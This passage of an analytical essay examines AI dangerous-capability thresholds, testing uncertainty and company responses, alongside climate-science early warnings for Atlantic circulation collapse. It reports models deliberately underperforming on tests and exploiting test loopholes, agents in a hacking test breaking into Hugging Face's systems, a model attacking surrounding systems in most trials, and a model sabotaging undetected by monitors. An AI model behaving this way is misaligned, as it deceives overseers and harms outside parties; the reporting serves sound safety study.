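Even a thousand failed attempts would not reduce the 10% chance that the model is failing deliberately. Testers need a different kind of evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or its results after further training on the task. Written reasoning may become less useful, since AISI also reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

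Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can also overstate a model's ability, because models increasingly exploit loopholes in them. A model that finds an unintended shortcut may score well without the ability the test was meant to measure. Testers can catch many such cases by examining successful runs, but deliberate failure is harder to detect because it can look exactly like a lack of ability.

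### "Has reached", "has not reached" and "cannot rule out"

Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a 20% success rate on the 32-step network. The newer version of Mythos Preview has reached it, since even the lower end of its interval is 26%. The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 extend from below 20% to above it, so a tester could say only that these models may have reached the threshold.

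If the threshold is a 20% success rate, ten failures in ten attempts are inconclusive, because the model's true success rate could still be 20%. After 17 straight failures, the upper end of the confidence interval drops to 19.5%, and the tester can say that the model has not reached the threshold. The tester must also be confident that the model had a large enough budget, the right tools and no reason to fail on purpose. "Has not reached" is therefore usually the hardest verdict to support, even though it is the one that a company wanting to release a model has the most reason to give.

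OpenAI changed its assessment of Astra from "cannot rule out" to "has reached" in less than four weeks, but slower testing could leave a model's status open for much longer. During that time, a company's obligations depend on which wording triggers a response. If it must act only once a model "has reached" a threshold, it can delay safeguards by running few or easy tests. If it must act whenever it "cannot rule out" the threshold, poor testing means it must keep safeguards in place until it has better evidence. The second rule is safer for severe harms, because unnecessary safeguards are usually easier to reverse than a catastrophe. It will also restrict some harmless models, and this problem will grow as quick tests become less able to show that a model is safe.

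A policy that uses a "cannot rule out" standard has to state which success rate testers must exclude, and with how much confidence. Otherwise the phrase could apply to any model that has attempted the task, because no finite set of tests can exclude every nonzero success rate. With 95% confidence intervals, 17 straight failures exclude a success rate of 20%, but excluding a rate of 1% takes 368 straight failures.

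## Early-warning signals in climate science and AI

Tests show what an AI model can do now, but a developer that needs months to build safeguards also needs a warning before one of its next models reaches a threshold. Climate scientists have looked for this kind of warning in how a system recovers from small shocks.

### Slower recovery from small shocks

An unusually cold winter can disturb an ocean current, which then drifts back to its usual strength. Near some tipping points, the forces that bring a system back grow weaker, so the system takes longer to recover. Scientists call this critical slowing down. In the simple tipping model, the recovery rate falls from 2 to zero as the control variable rises from zero to its critical value.

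Small shocks happen all the time, so slowing down leaves a trace in routine measurements. If k is the recovery rate, s is the strength of the random shocks and t is the time between two measurements, then

variance = s<sup>2</sup>/(2k)

correlation = e<sup>−kt</sup>

The variance measures how widely the system swings around its normal state. The correlation measures how closely each measurement resembles the one before. Both rise as k falls:

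| Recovery rate (k) | Time for half of a shock to fade | Correlation from one year to the next | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 8 months | 0.37 | 0.5 s<sup>2</sup> |
| 0.1 a year | 7 years | 0.90 | 5 s<sup>2</sup> |

Other changes can produce a similar pattern. The variance would also rise tenfold if k stayed the same and the shocks became about 3.2 times as strong, so stormier weather could look like a loss of stability. The correlation does not depend on the strength of the shocks, but it rises if the shocks last longer.

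### A date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Scientists have argued most about these signals in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). Direct, continuous measurements began only in 2004, and *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations* cites an estimate that detecting a decline would take 29 to 67 years of such measurements. Researchers therefore use "fingerprints", indirect measures with longer records. The most common one compares the surface temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic with the global average, because a weaker circulation carries less heat there.

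In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Boers (2021) reported that such fingerprints were recovering more slowly from shocks. He estimated the recovery rate with a method that allows for shocks becoming more persistent. He did not claim to know how much time was left before a collapse, and he called for work to establish how close the threshold was in *Major Atlantic ocean current system might be approaching critical threshold*, a press release from his institute in Potsdam, PIK.

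In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) tried to use critical slowing down to estimate when the collapse would happen. They used monthly sea temperatures from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global change from the change in the North Atlantic, because northern seas warm faster than the world as a whole. They then calculated the variance and correlation in a moving 50-year window. Both left their normal range in the window centred on about 1970, which ends in about 1995.

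To estimate a tipping date, they assumed that the AMOC behaves like the simple tipping model near its critical value, and that the control variable has moved towards that value at a steady pace since 1924. The square of the recovery rate k then falls linearly and reaches zero at the tipping point. For example, if k fell from 1 per year in 1924 to 0.5 in 2020, its square fell from 1 to 0.25 in 96 years. At that pace, the square would reach zero 32 years later, in 2052. If k was 0.6 in 2020, the date would be 2074, and if it was 0.4, the date would be 2038.

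Errors of that size are hard to avoid. Under the Ditlevsens' approximation, a variance estimated from 50 years of data has a standard error of about 20% when k is 1 per year, but about 63% when k is 0.1 per year. A system that changes more slowly provides fewer independent measurements over the same period, so the signal becomes harder to measure as it grows.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's best estimate for the collapse of the Atlantic Ocean current is 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. The range first published was 2025 to 2095, as reported in Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024) disclosed in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* that a coding error had shifted the estimate by eight years, and the journal published their *Author Correction* (2025) the following August.

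### Why others reject the date

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that nobody can reliably date a tipping point from such data. Boers, a co-author, had reported the slowing down in 2021.

The first test used simulated data from a system that has no tipping point. The Ditlevsens' method gave a tipping date every time. A method that extrapolates the correlation correctly predicted no tipping point in only about a quarter of cases. A third method, which extrapolates the recovery rate and allows for persistent shocks, gave a date about half the time, because random error was as likely to tilt the trend toward a tipping point as away from one. All three methods assume that a tipping point lies ahead, so they can estimate when it will come but are poor at showing whether it exists.

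The temperature record is also less trustworthy than it looks. Measurements were sparse before the middle of the twentieth century, and the people who compile global datasets fill the gaps with methods that can smooth out natural swings. As coverage improves, the variance in the data rises even if the ocean has not changed. The Ditlevsens had judged variance to be the more reliable of the two signals, but of the datasets compared, only the one they used shows it rising over the whole period.

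The date also depends on which measurements go into the calculation:

| Data and method | Estimated collapse |
|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected | 2065 (2037 to 2109) |
| The same, subtracting the global change once | 2123 (2075 to 2288) |
| The same, subtracting the global change three times | 2068 (2037 to 2101) |
| Ben-Yami and colleagues, other datasets and fingerprints | From this millennium to beyond the year 4700, and in some cases never |
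| Ben-Yami and colleagues, allowing for the uncertainty in the observations | From 2050 to never |

Even perfect data would leave the future pressure on the AMOC unknown. The Ditlevsens' method assumes that this pressure will keep following its past trend. The logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, which largely determines the gas's warming effect, has risen in a nearly straight line since 1850, but according to Ben-Yami and colleagues, it would continue to do so only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and rapid growth in fossil fuels.

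The Ditlevsens had acknowledged that the true uncertainty would be larger if their model was wrong. Their critics still think that slowing down is worth looking for, and report that the recovery rate in AMOC fingerprints has weakened significantly even after allowing for uncertainty in the data. A weaker recovery rate means that the system is less stable than it was. That claim is more modest than predicting a date, needs fewer assumptions, and is easier to defend on the evidence so far.

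### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

Boers (2026), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, looked for the signal in 27 climate models' simulations of the past. None showed slowing down in the sea temperature fingerprint, although the observations do. He infers that no process outside the AMOC produces the signal in these models, so the observed signal probably reflects a change in the AMOC itself. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the models include every process that matters. The simulations also have complete data, so they can't rule out a false signal caused by gaps in the real record.

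Shell records cover a longer period. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* uses them to describe two periods when the region lost stability. The AMOC did not collapse after the earlier one, so a loss of stability can evidently end without a collapse.

The AMOC might also fail in stages. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, built a simple model in which water stops sinking in one region before another. Different measurements of the same model gave different trends, which made it hard to tell whether a partial or full collapse would follow, and when.

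In June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries met to discuss the evidence on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams et al., 2026) reports broad agreement that the AMOC will weaken as the world warms, and that early-warning signals such as critical slowing down are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. The experts disagreed on whether the AMOC has already weakened, whether the sea temperature fingerprint is reliable and whether realistic warming could tip the circulation.

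### False alarms and tipping without warning

A signal that often precedes tipping can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 systems will tip. If an indicator flags 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, it gives 35 alarms, of which only 23% are true. To interpret an alarm, people need to know how often the indicator flags systems that do not tip.

Early-warning signals are less reliable when change is fast. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) tested the standard indicators on a simplified model of the AMOC under rapid forcing and found that they tended to flag runs that never tipped. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) adds that critical slowing down can at best show that a system is approaching a tipping point. Whether the system will tip also depends on what people do next, which past data can't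 show.

A random shock can also tip a system with little or no warning while its recovery rate is still high. In the Ditlevsens' simulations, a 50-year window reliably detects the rise in variance from about 60 years before the critical date. By about 20 years before that date, random shocks would tip the system within 50 years on average, so it might tip before the critical date.

Speed alone can also tip a system. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide at different rates in one climate model. At 2.5 parts per million a year, close to today's 2.6, the AMOC began to collapse at about 2 °C of warming, but at 0.5 parts per million a year it remained stable up to 5.5 °C. Slow warming gave the deep ocean time to adjust, so surface water could still sink, while fast warming made the surface water too light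 before the deep ocean had adjusted. The temperatures are uncertain because the researchers had added fresh water to the model's North Atlantic to correct a known bias, which also made the circulation easier to tip. But if the rate matters this much, no single warming threshold can describe the risk.

Simulations show how much data a reliable warning might require. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated records that ended in collapse with 50,000 that did not, and found that the standard indicators could not distinguish the two groups 200 years ahead.

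Some researchers look for physical signs instead. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) proposes tracking how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) reports a simulation in which the Gulf Stream shifted 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed.

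*Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) examines a simulated collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation in which variance and correlation fell beforehand instead of rising. A new indicator based on the circulation's structure at different depths gave an alarm 77 years ahead, compared with 29 years for the freshwater signal. It also detected all four other collapses caused by a gradual push, but missed three sudden ones caused by random shocks, for which less detailed data were available. Herrera-Marín fixed the method in advance and tested its timing on new data, but the timing failed the test. The indicator may therefore show that a collapse is near, but not when it will come.

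### How AI developers try to get a warning

AI developers have no signal equivalent to critical slowing down. Instead, they rely on tests easier than the dangerous task, warning levels set below the dangerous level, and extrapolation from past trends.

Google DeepMind uses an easier test for its alerts and sets the alert thresholds below the level it considers dangerous. The warning time this provides depends on how often the company tests. Suppose a score of 60% on a hacking test would be dangerous, the alert is set at 30%, and scores rise by five points a month. Models would then reach the alert level six months before the dangerous one. But if the company tests every three months and a model passes 30% the day after a test, the company would have only about three months left when it found out.

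Anthropic used easier tasks as a checkpoint in version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026. Before testing whether a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company checked whether it could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Failing these was enough to rule out the harder ability. If the model succeeded, Anthropic would start testing for the harder ability and aim to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place.

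A checkpoint like this takes little effort to apply and errs on the side of caution, but it stops being informative once models pass it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling out that level of ability with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Warnings can also come too late because testers underestimate a model. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, but an outsider using better techniques could still have seen the warning sign first.

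### How long a safety buffer lasts

Anthropic measured the difference between models in "effective compute", which counts both added computation and better algorithms. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full round of testing after either a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last round or six months of improvements made after a model's initial training.

Fourfold was strictly the interval between tests, but it worked much like a buffer, because each round had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level, and testers had to forecast the results of the next round. If a model was only just below that level, Anthropic could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. The actual buffer in Anthropic's first policy, since dropped, was sixfold.

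If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a buffer of size B lasts

12 × ln B / ln g months

Anthropic's current policy uses growth of 9 times a year as its example of normal progress. If progress were twice as fast, growth would be 81 times a year. Version 2.2 of the policy put average growth from 2018 to 2024 at about 35 times a year, the product of 4.2 for computation, 2.8 for algorithms and an informal estimate of 3 for later improvements.

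| Growth in a year | Fourfold buffer lasts | Sixfold buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 35 times | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 81 times | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

The difference between 9 and 35 comes largely from what each figure includes, but it removes almost three months of warning. A developer that states its buffer as a multiple of compute also has to explain how it measures growth so that others can convert the buffer into time.

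A warning is useful only if the time it provides, minus any delay in testing, is longer than the time needed to finish the safeguards. Anthropic's experience gives a rough estimate of how long safeguards take. In October 2024, the company said its teams were already building stronger protections against misuse, including vetting of some users, filters that check requests and answers as they appear, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a procedure for responding when someone finds a way around the safeguards. It first applied these protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The work therefore took at least seven months, and probably longer, since Anthropic had promised such protections in September 2023.

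At ninefold growth a year, a fourfold buffer would barely have covered seven months, and allowing one month for testing, which was Anthropic's target, would have used up the margin. At double speed, or 81-fold growth a year, the buffer would have run out more than three months too soon. Doubling the speed of progress squares the buffer required, so a buffer that lasts seven months has to be 3.6-fold at the normal rate and 13-fold at double speed.

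One company's experience with one set of safeguards is weak evidence, and other protections may take longer. In Version 2.2, Anthropic expected that some future models would need security against theft by governments, but it had not yet specified that security. A developer can also start preparing safeguards before any warning sign appears, as Anthropic did, and pause if it runs out of time. Both reduce the lead time it needs, though a pause costs more the longer it lasts.

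### How forecasts of AI ability have fared

A buffer also depends on the company's forecast of how fast the next models will improve. Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions from professional forecasters. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, but it solved 50.3%. The same forecasters overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

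In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems reached gold-medal level on the Olympiad's questions in 2025. A single surprise doesn't prove that a low probability was wrong, but this one fits the pattern of the MATH forecasts.

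Extending a trend can fail in the same way. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the earlier trend implied a score of about 151 for Claude Mythos Preview, but the model scored 161. The earlier trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss also did not predict the much faster fall in 2026. Both forecasts relied on the same assumption as the Ditlevsens' date, that past pressure would continue at a steady pace.

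Test developers have had mixed results predicting how long their tests will stay difficult. The UK AI Security Institute correctly predicted that its undefended networks would soon be too easy, but misjudged how long its hardened network would stay difficult.

This record probably exaggerates how often forecasters are too cautious, because people remember a surprising advance better than a forecast that came true. It is still a reason to size buffers for faster growth than the recent trend. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress through 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A buffer designed only for the current rate would fail if progress accelerated dramatically, which is when it would be most needed.

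### What AI can borrow from climate science

Critical slowing down requires a stable state that a system returns to after a shock. A model's hacking ability has no such state. When a developer finds a better training method, the ability rises and stays at the higher level, so there is no recovery to measure.

In theory, AI research as a whole might show a similar signal. In the economic model of self-improvement, suppose a lucky discovery puts efficiency 10% above its trend. If the feedback strength E is below 1, the lead shrinks because later improvements are harder to find. With efficiency doubling about once a year and no growth in staff or chips, half of the lead would fade in roughly 1/(1 − E) years, which is two years if E is 0.5 and 20 years if E is 0.95. Recovery would therefore slow as E approached 1, the point at which the feedback sustains itself. But no one has established such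 a signal in real data, and a few years of records from companies that keep adding chips would be unlikely to reveal one.

AI developers can repeat their experiments, whereas climate scientists have only one Atlantic to study, with one record. A developer can keep its old models, run a new test on all of them, vary the budget and check a new model at several points during training. Once a model has reached a threshold, the developer can go back and see which easier tests showed warning signs and how far ahead. On the 32-step network attack, for example, models that never finished already completed well above zero steps on average.

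Ben-Yami and colleagues exposed the mistake of looking back only at warnings that proved correct, and their most telling test used a system that could not tip. The equivalent for AI is to count the cases in which a model passed the easier test but no later model reached the dangerous level within the expected time. If an alert sounded for ten abilities and only three reached that level within a year, a developer would know that the alert is cautious and could decide whether the extra safeguards were worthwhile.

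The number of cases will remain small for some time, because few models have reached a dangerous level and each new generation may differ from the last. Companies also replace tests once models master them, which interrupts the record of results, and outsiders usually cannot test unreleased or retired models. A company could partly make up for this by publishing a forecast each time it tests a model, including the earliest date at which it expects a successor to reach the threshold. The next round of tests would show how good its warnings are.

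## What companies did when models reached thresholds

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. It still applied the stronger protections required at that threshold, which it had not done for any earlier model.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* presents this decision as a precaution. Anthropic said it might relax the AI Safety Level 3 protections if further tests cleared the model. But its policy at the time required them for any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, so it had little choice under its own rules. Nine months later, the evidence was still ambiguous and the protections remained in place.

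The safeguards had two parts. Automatic filters checked requests and answers and blocked a narrow class of information about weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from criminals and other skilled groups, though not from governments. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would have to copy them very slowly or make a transfer that is easy to notice.

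Anthropic reported no delay to the release. When it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had warned that its next models might need these protections, and it built them before it was sure they were needed.

Outsiders could read a redacted version of Anthropic's case that its safeguards were good enough. The policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as putting significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon, and acknowledges that a stricter reader might demand protection on every route. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours. Anthropic deployed smaller filters than the ones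 in the challenge and warned that the smaller ones might be weaker.

The best evidence that the threshold caused any of this comes from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He has an interest in saying so, but he also admits to doubts about whether the result justified the effort. He reports that staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights, while others aimed for less protection.

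### OpenAI's first High ratings

OpenAI did something similar two months later. In June 2025, it described how it was preparing for models that might reach its High level in biology. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same explanation, in almost the same words, for the company's next major model.

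The independent review *ChatGPT Agent* found that the system did about as well on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities as o3, an earlier model that was not rated High. OpenAI may have had good reasons for rating the new system High, since it could do more on a user's behalf, but an outsider who saw only the scores could not have predicted that decision. That same month, OpenAI worked with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to look for security flaws in ChatGPT agent. This was a useful outside check on security, but it did not test whether the biology rating was right.

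In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added automatic filters and reviewed past activity for signs of attackers. It also ran a pilot programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to give vetted users more of its models' hacking ability than the public gets. OpenAI says it has strengthened these safeguards with every launch since.

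The High level requires safeguards before release but does not require OpenAI to stop work, so none of these ratings showed whether the company would stop because of a threshold.

### Astra and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in the summer of 2026 for two reasons, the first of which was a security failure. During a hacking test for which OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, the AI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but the incident exposed weaknesses in the computer systems OpenAI used to train and test all its models.

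The second reason was that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Tests in the first week of August showed a large advance in the model's hacking ability. OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

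OpenAI's statements make it possible to assign most of the stoppages to one cause or the other:

| What stopped | Main reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored a limited version "fairly quickly", then reviewed each type of work |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
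| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Possible Critical rating | From 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| A large training run for future versions of Astra | Both | Until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Both | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Astra's release | Mainly the possible Critical rating | At most 27 days |

The last figure is an upper limit, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and nobody outside the company knows when Astra would otherwise have come out. Astra was still unreleased on 7 August and came out on 3 September, so the announcement cannot have delayed the release by more than 27 days.

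Some of the slowdown would have happened without any threshold. OpenAI ties the two-week training pause to the incident. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in the same week as the Astra announcement that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On 18 August, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the incident and the possible Critical rating, so the causes of the longest delay, to the large training run, cannot be fully separated.

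The threshold had clearer effects on how people inside OpenAI could use Astra. After the incident, OpenAI had already begun monitoring its strongest models whenever they used tools during training or testing. On 7 August, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computation as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also applied its strictest security rules to all work with Astra, and some training continued because it already met them.

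### From "cannot rule out" to release

Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI gathered more evidence by having its own experts ask Astra to break into a widely used browser and operating system. The experts could supervise for safety but not suggest ideas. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They had Astra try again on the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The second attempt mattered because the Critical level concerns hardened targets.

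The outside evidence was less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges set by the security company Irregular, but none of the seven hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the higher rating, although it could have used that result to argue for a lower one.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough. The Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership had decided that they were sufficient for release. Both relied on an internal report, but the public has only a summary of it. OpenAI's framework requires development to halt at the Critical level only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so it no longer required a halt by the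 time OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level. Outsiders can't tell whether the date of the announcement depended on when the evidence became conclusive or on when the safeguards were ready.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying users were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Approved defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This was one of two tiers that OpenAI had introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), three days after its first warning about Astra. In November, OpenAI offered vetted users a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

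Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that these restrictions also keep some businesses and agencies from using Astra to repair their own systems. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

The published evidence on the safeguards is encouraging but incomplete. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has additional safeguards because Astra did not refuse the remaining requests, about one in 12. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra did not try in any test.

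Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that not failing these tests does not show that Astra is reliable in every setting. The card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and, when told to, can sometimes carry out sabotage without the monitors detecting it. This weakens the case for release, which relies partly on monitoring. OpenAI replies that Astra is also less likely to break the rules in the first place.

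The UK AI Security Institute's supporting results came in December, three months after the release. The institute tested the model with its safeguards switched off, so the results were evidence about the rating, not about whether the model was safe to release.

Astra did not reach every threshold. It found the cause of 78% of a set of real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability in AI self-improvement. It also scored below the provisional thresholds on four tests for the Critical level in biology, three of them new. OpenAI has begun to prepare for the Critical level, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to work out which threats and safeguards to consider.

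### Google DeepMind, xAI and a restriction without a threshold

In the records reviewed here, which run through Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind has reported models passing its alert threshold for helping cyberattackers but not the critical level. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records this result for one model, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* summarises the same result for a later one. Outsiders can see that a model passed the alert threshold, but they have little means of checking that it was still below the critical level, because that depends on the company's own estimate of expected harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* likewise criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

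xAI's records are harder to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as "appropriate for its capability threshold" and gives refusal training as an example. xAI let outside evaluators test how well an early version refused harmful requests. That fits xAI's policy, whose limit concerns refusals and not ability.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to a chosen group of technology and security companies because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had no threshold for this ability and had dropped cyber from its policy six weeks earlier. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), no AI company had taken this approach with a new model before. Anthropic released a safer version in June.

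This case makes it harder to conclude that thresholds led to the limits on Astra, because OpenAI might have restricted such a capable model anyway. But a threshold does give outsiders a standard to hold a company to, since anyone can compare OpenAI's handling of Astra with what its framework requires at the Critical level. Anthropic had not published a level of hacking ability at which it would restrict a model, so nobody could say whether it had acted too early or too late.

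### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned the most demanding future ones, such as security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

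Its main argument is that if Anthropic paused while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This resembles games in which players hold back because they expect others to, but Karnofsky thinks the situation is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, one company's promise to pause would not persuade the others to match it, and only governments could bring about a general pause.

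He also doubts that a pause would work as a warning, because the evidence of danger is likely to stay ambiguous for a long time and a company that paused over it might seem to be raising a false alarm.

Anthropic's second argument is that the thresholds in its old policy gave it an incentive to underestimate its models. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The policy seemed to require security against theft by governments at that point, and RAND has said that the highest standard of such security is "currently not possible". Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have meant pausing for years. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he did not want its assessments to depend on resisting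 that pressure.

Whether a company should act on ambiguous test results depends partly on the cost of the response. Suppose a company believes that acting would prevent $2 billion of harm if its model is dangerous, and none if it isn't. It should act if the probability of danger is greater than the cost of acting divided by $2 billion. Filters that cost $10 million are worth adding if that probability is above 0.5%, while a pause that costs $1 billion is worthwhile only above 50%. The company could therefore sensibly add filters but refuse to pause, given the same test results. If its policy demands a pause, the easiest way to avoid one is to conclude that the model has not reached the threshold.

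### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accused Anthropic of going back on its word. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Others objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever the condition is about to be met.

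Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. The old policy also contained an escape clause. The first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

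The text supports Karnofsky's claim that the promise was never unconditional. But the clause was in a footnote, while Anthropic prominently described the policy as a commitment, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression this gave. METR's original proposal for these policies said that a developer relying on such a clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic avoided having to make that admission about a particular model by rewriting the policy before reaching the next thresholds.

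*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gives a mixed verdict on the change. They at first viewed it rather negatively, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits to high risk. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

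They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its models added. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in return. Anthropic's new risk reports cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. If that decision relies on how little risk Anthropic adds to what rivals already create, its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

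However, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also argue that if competition is the real obstacle, the company should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

### What the Astra slowdown says about pausing

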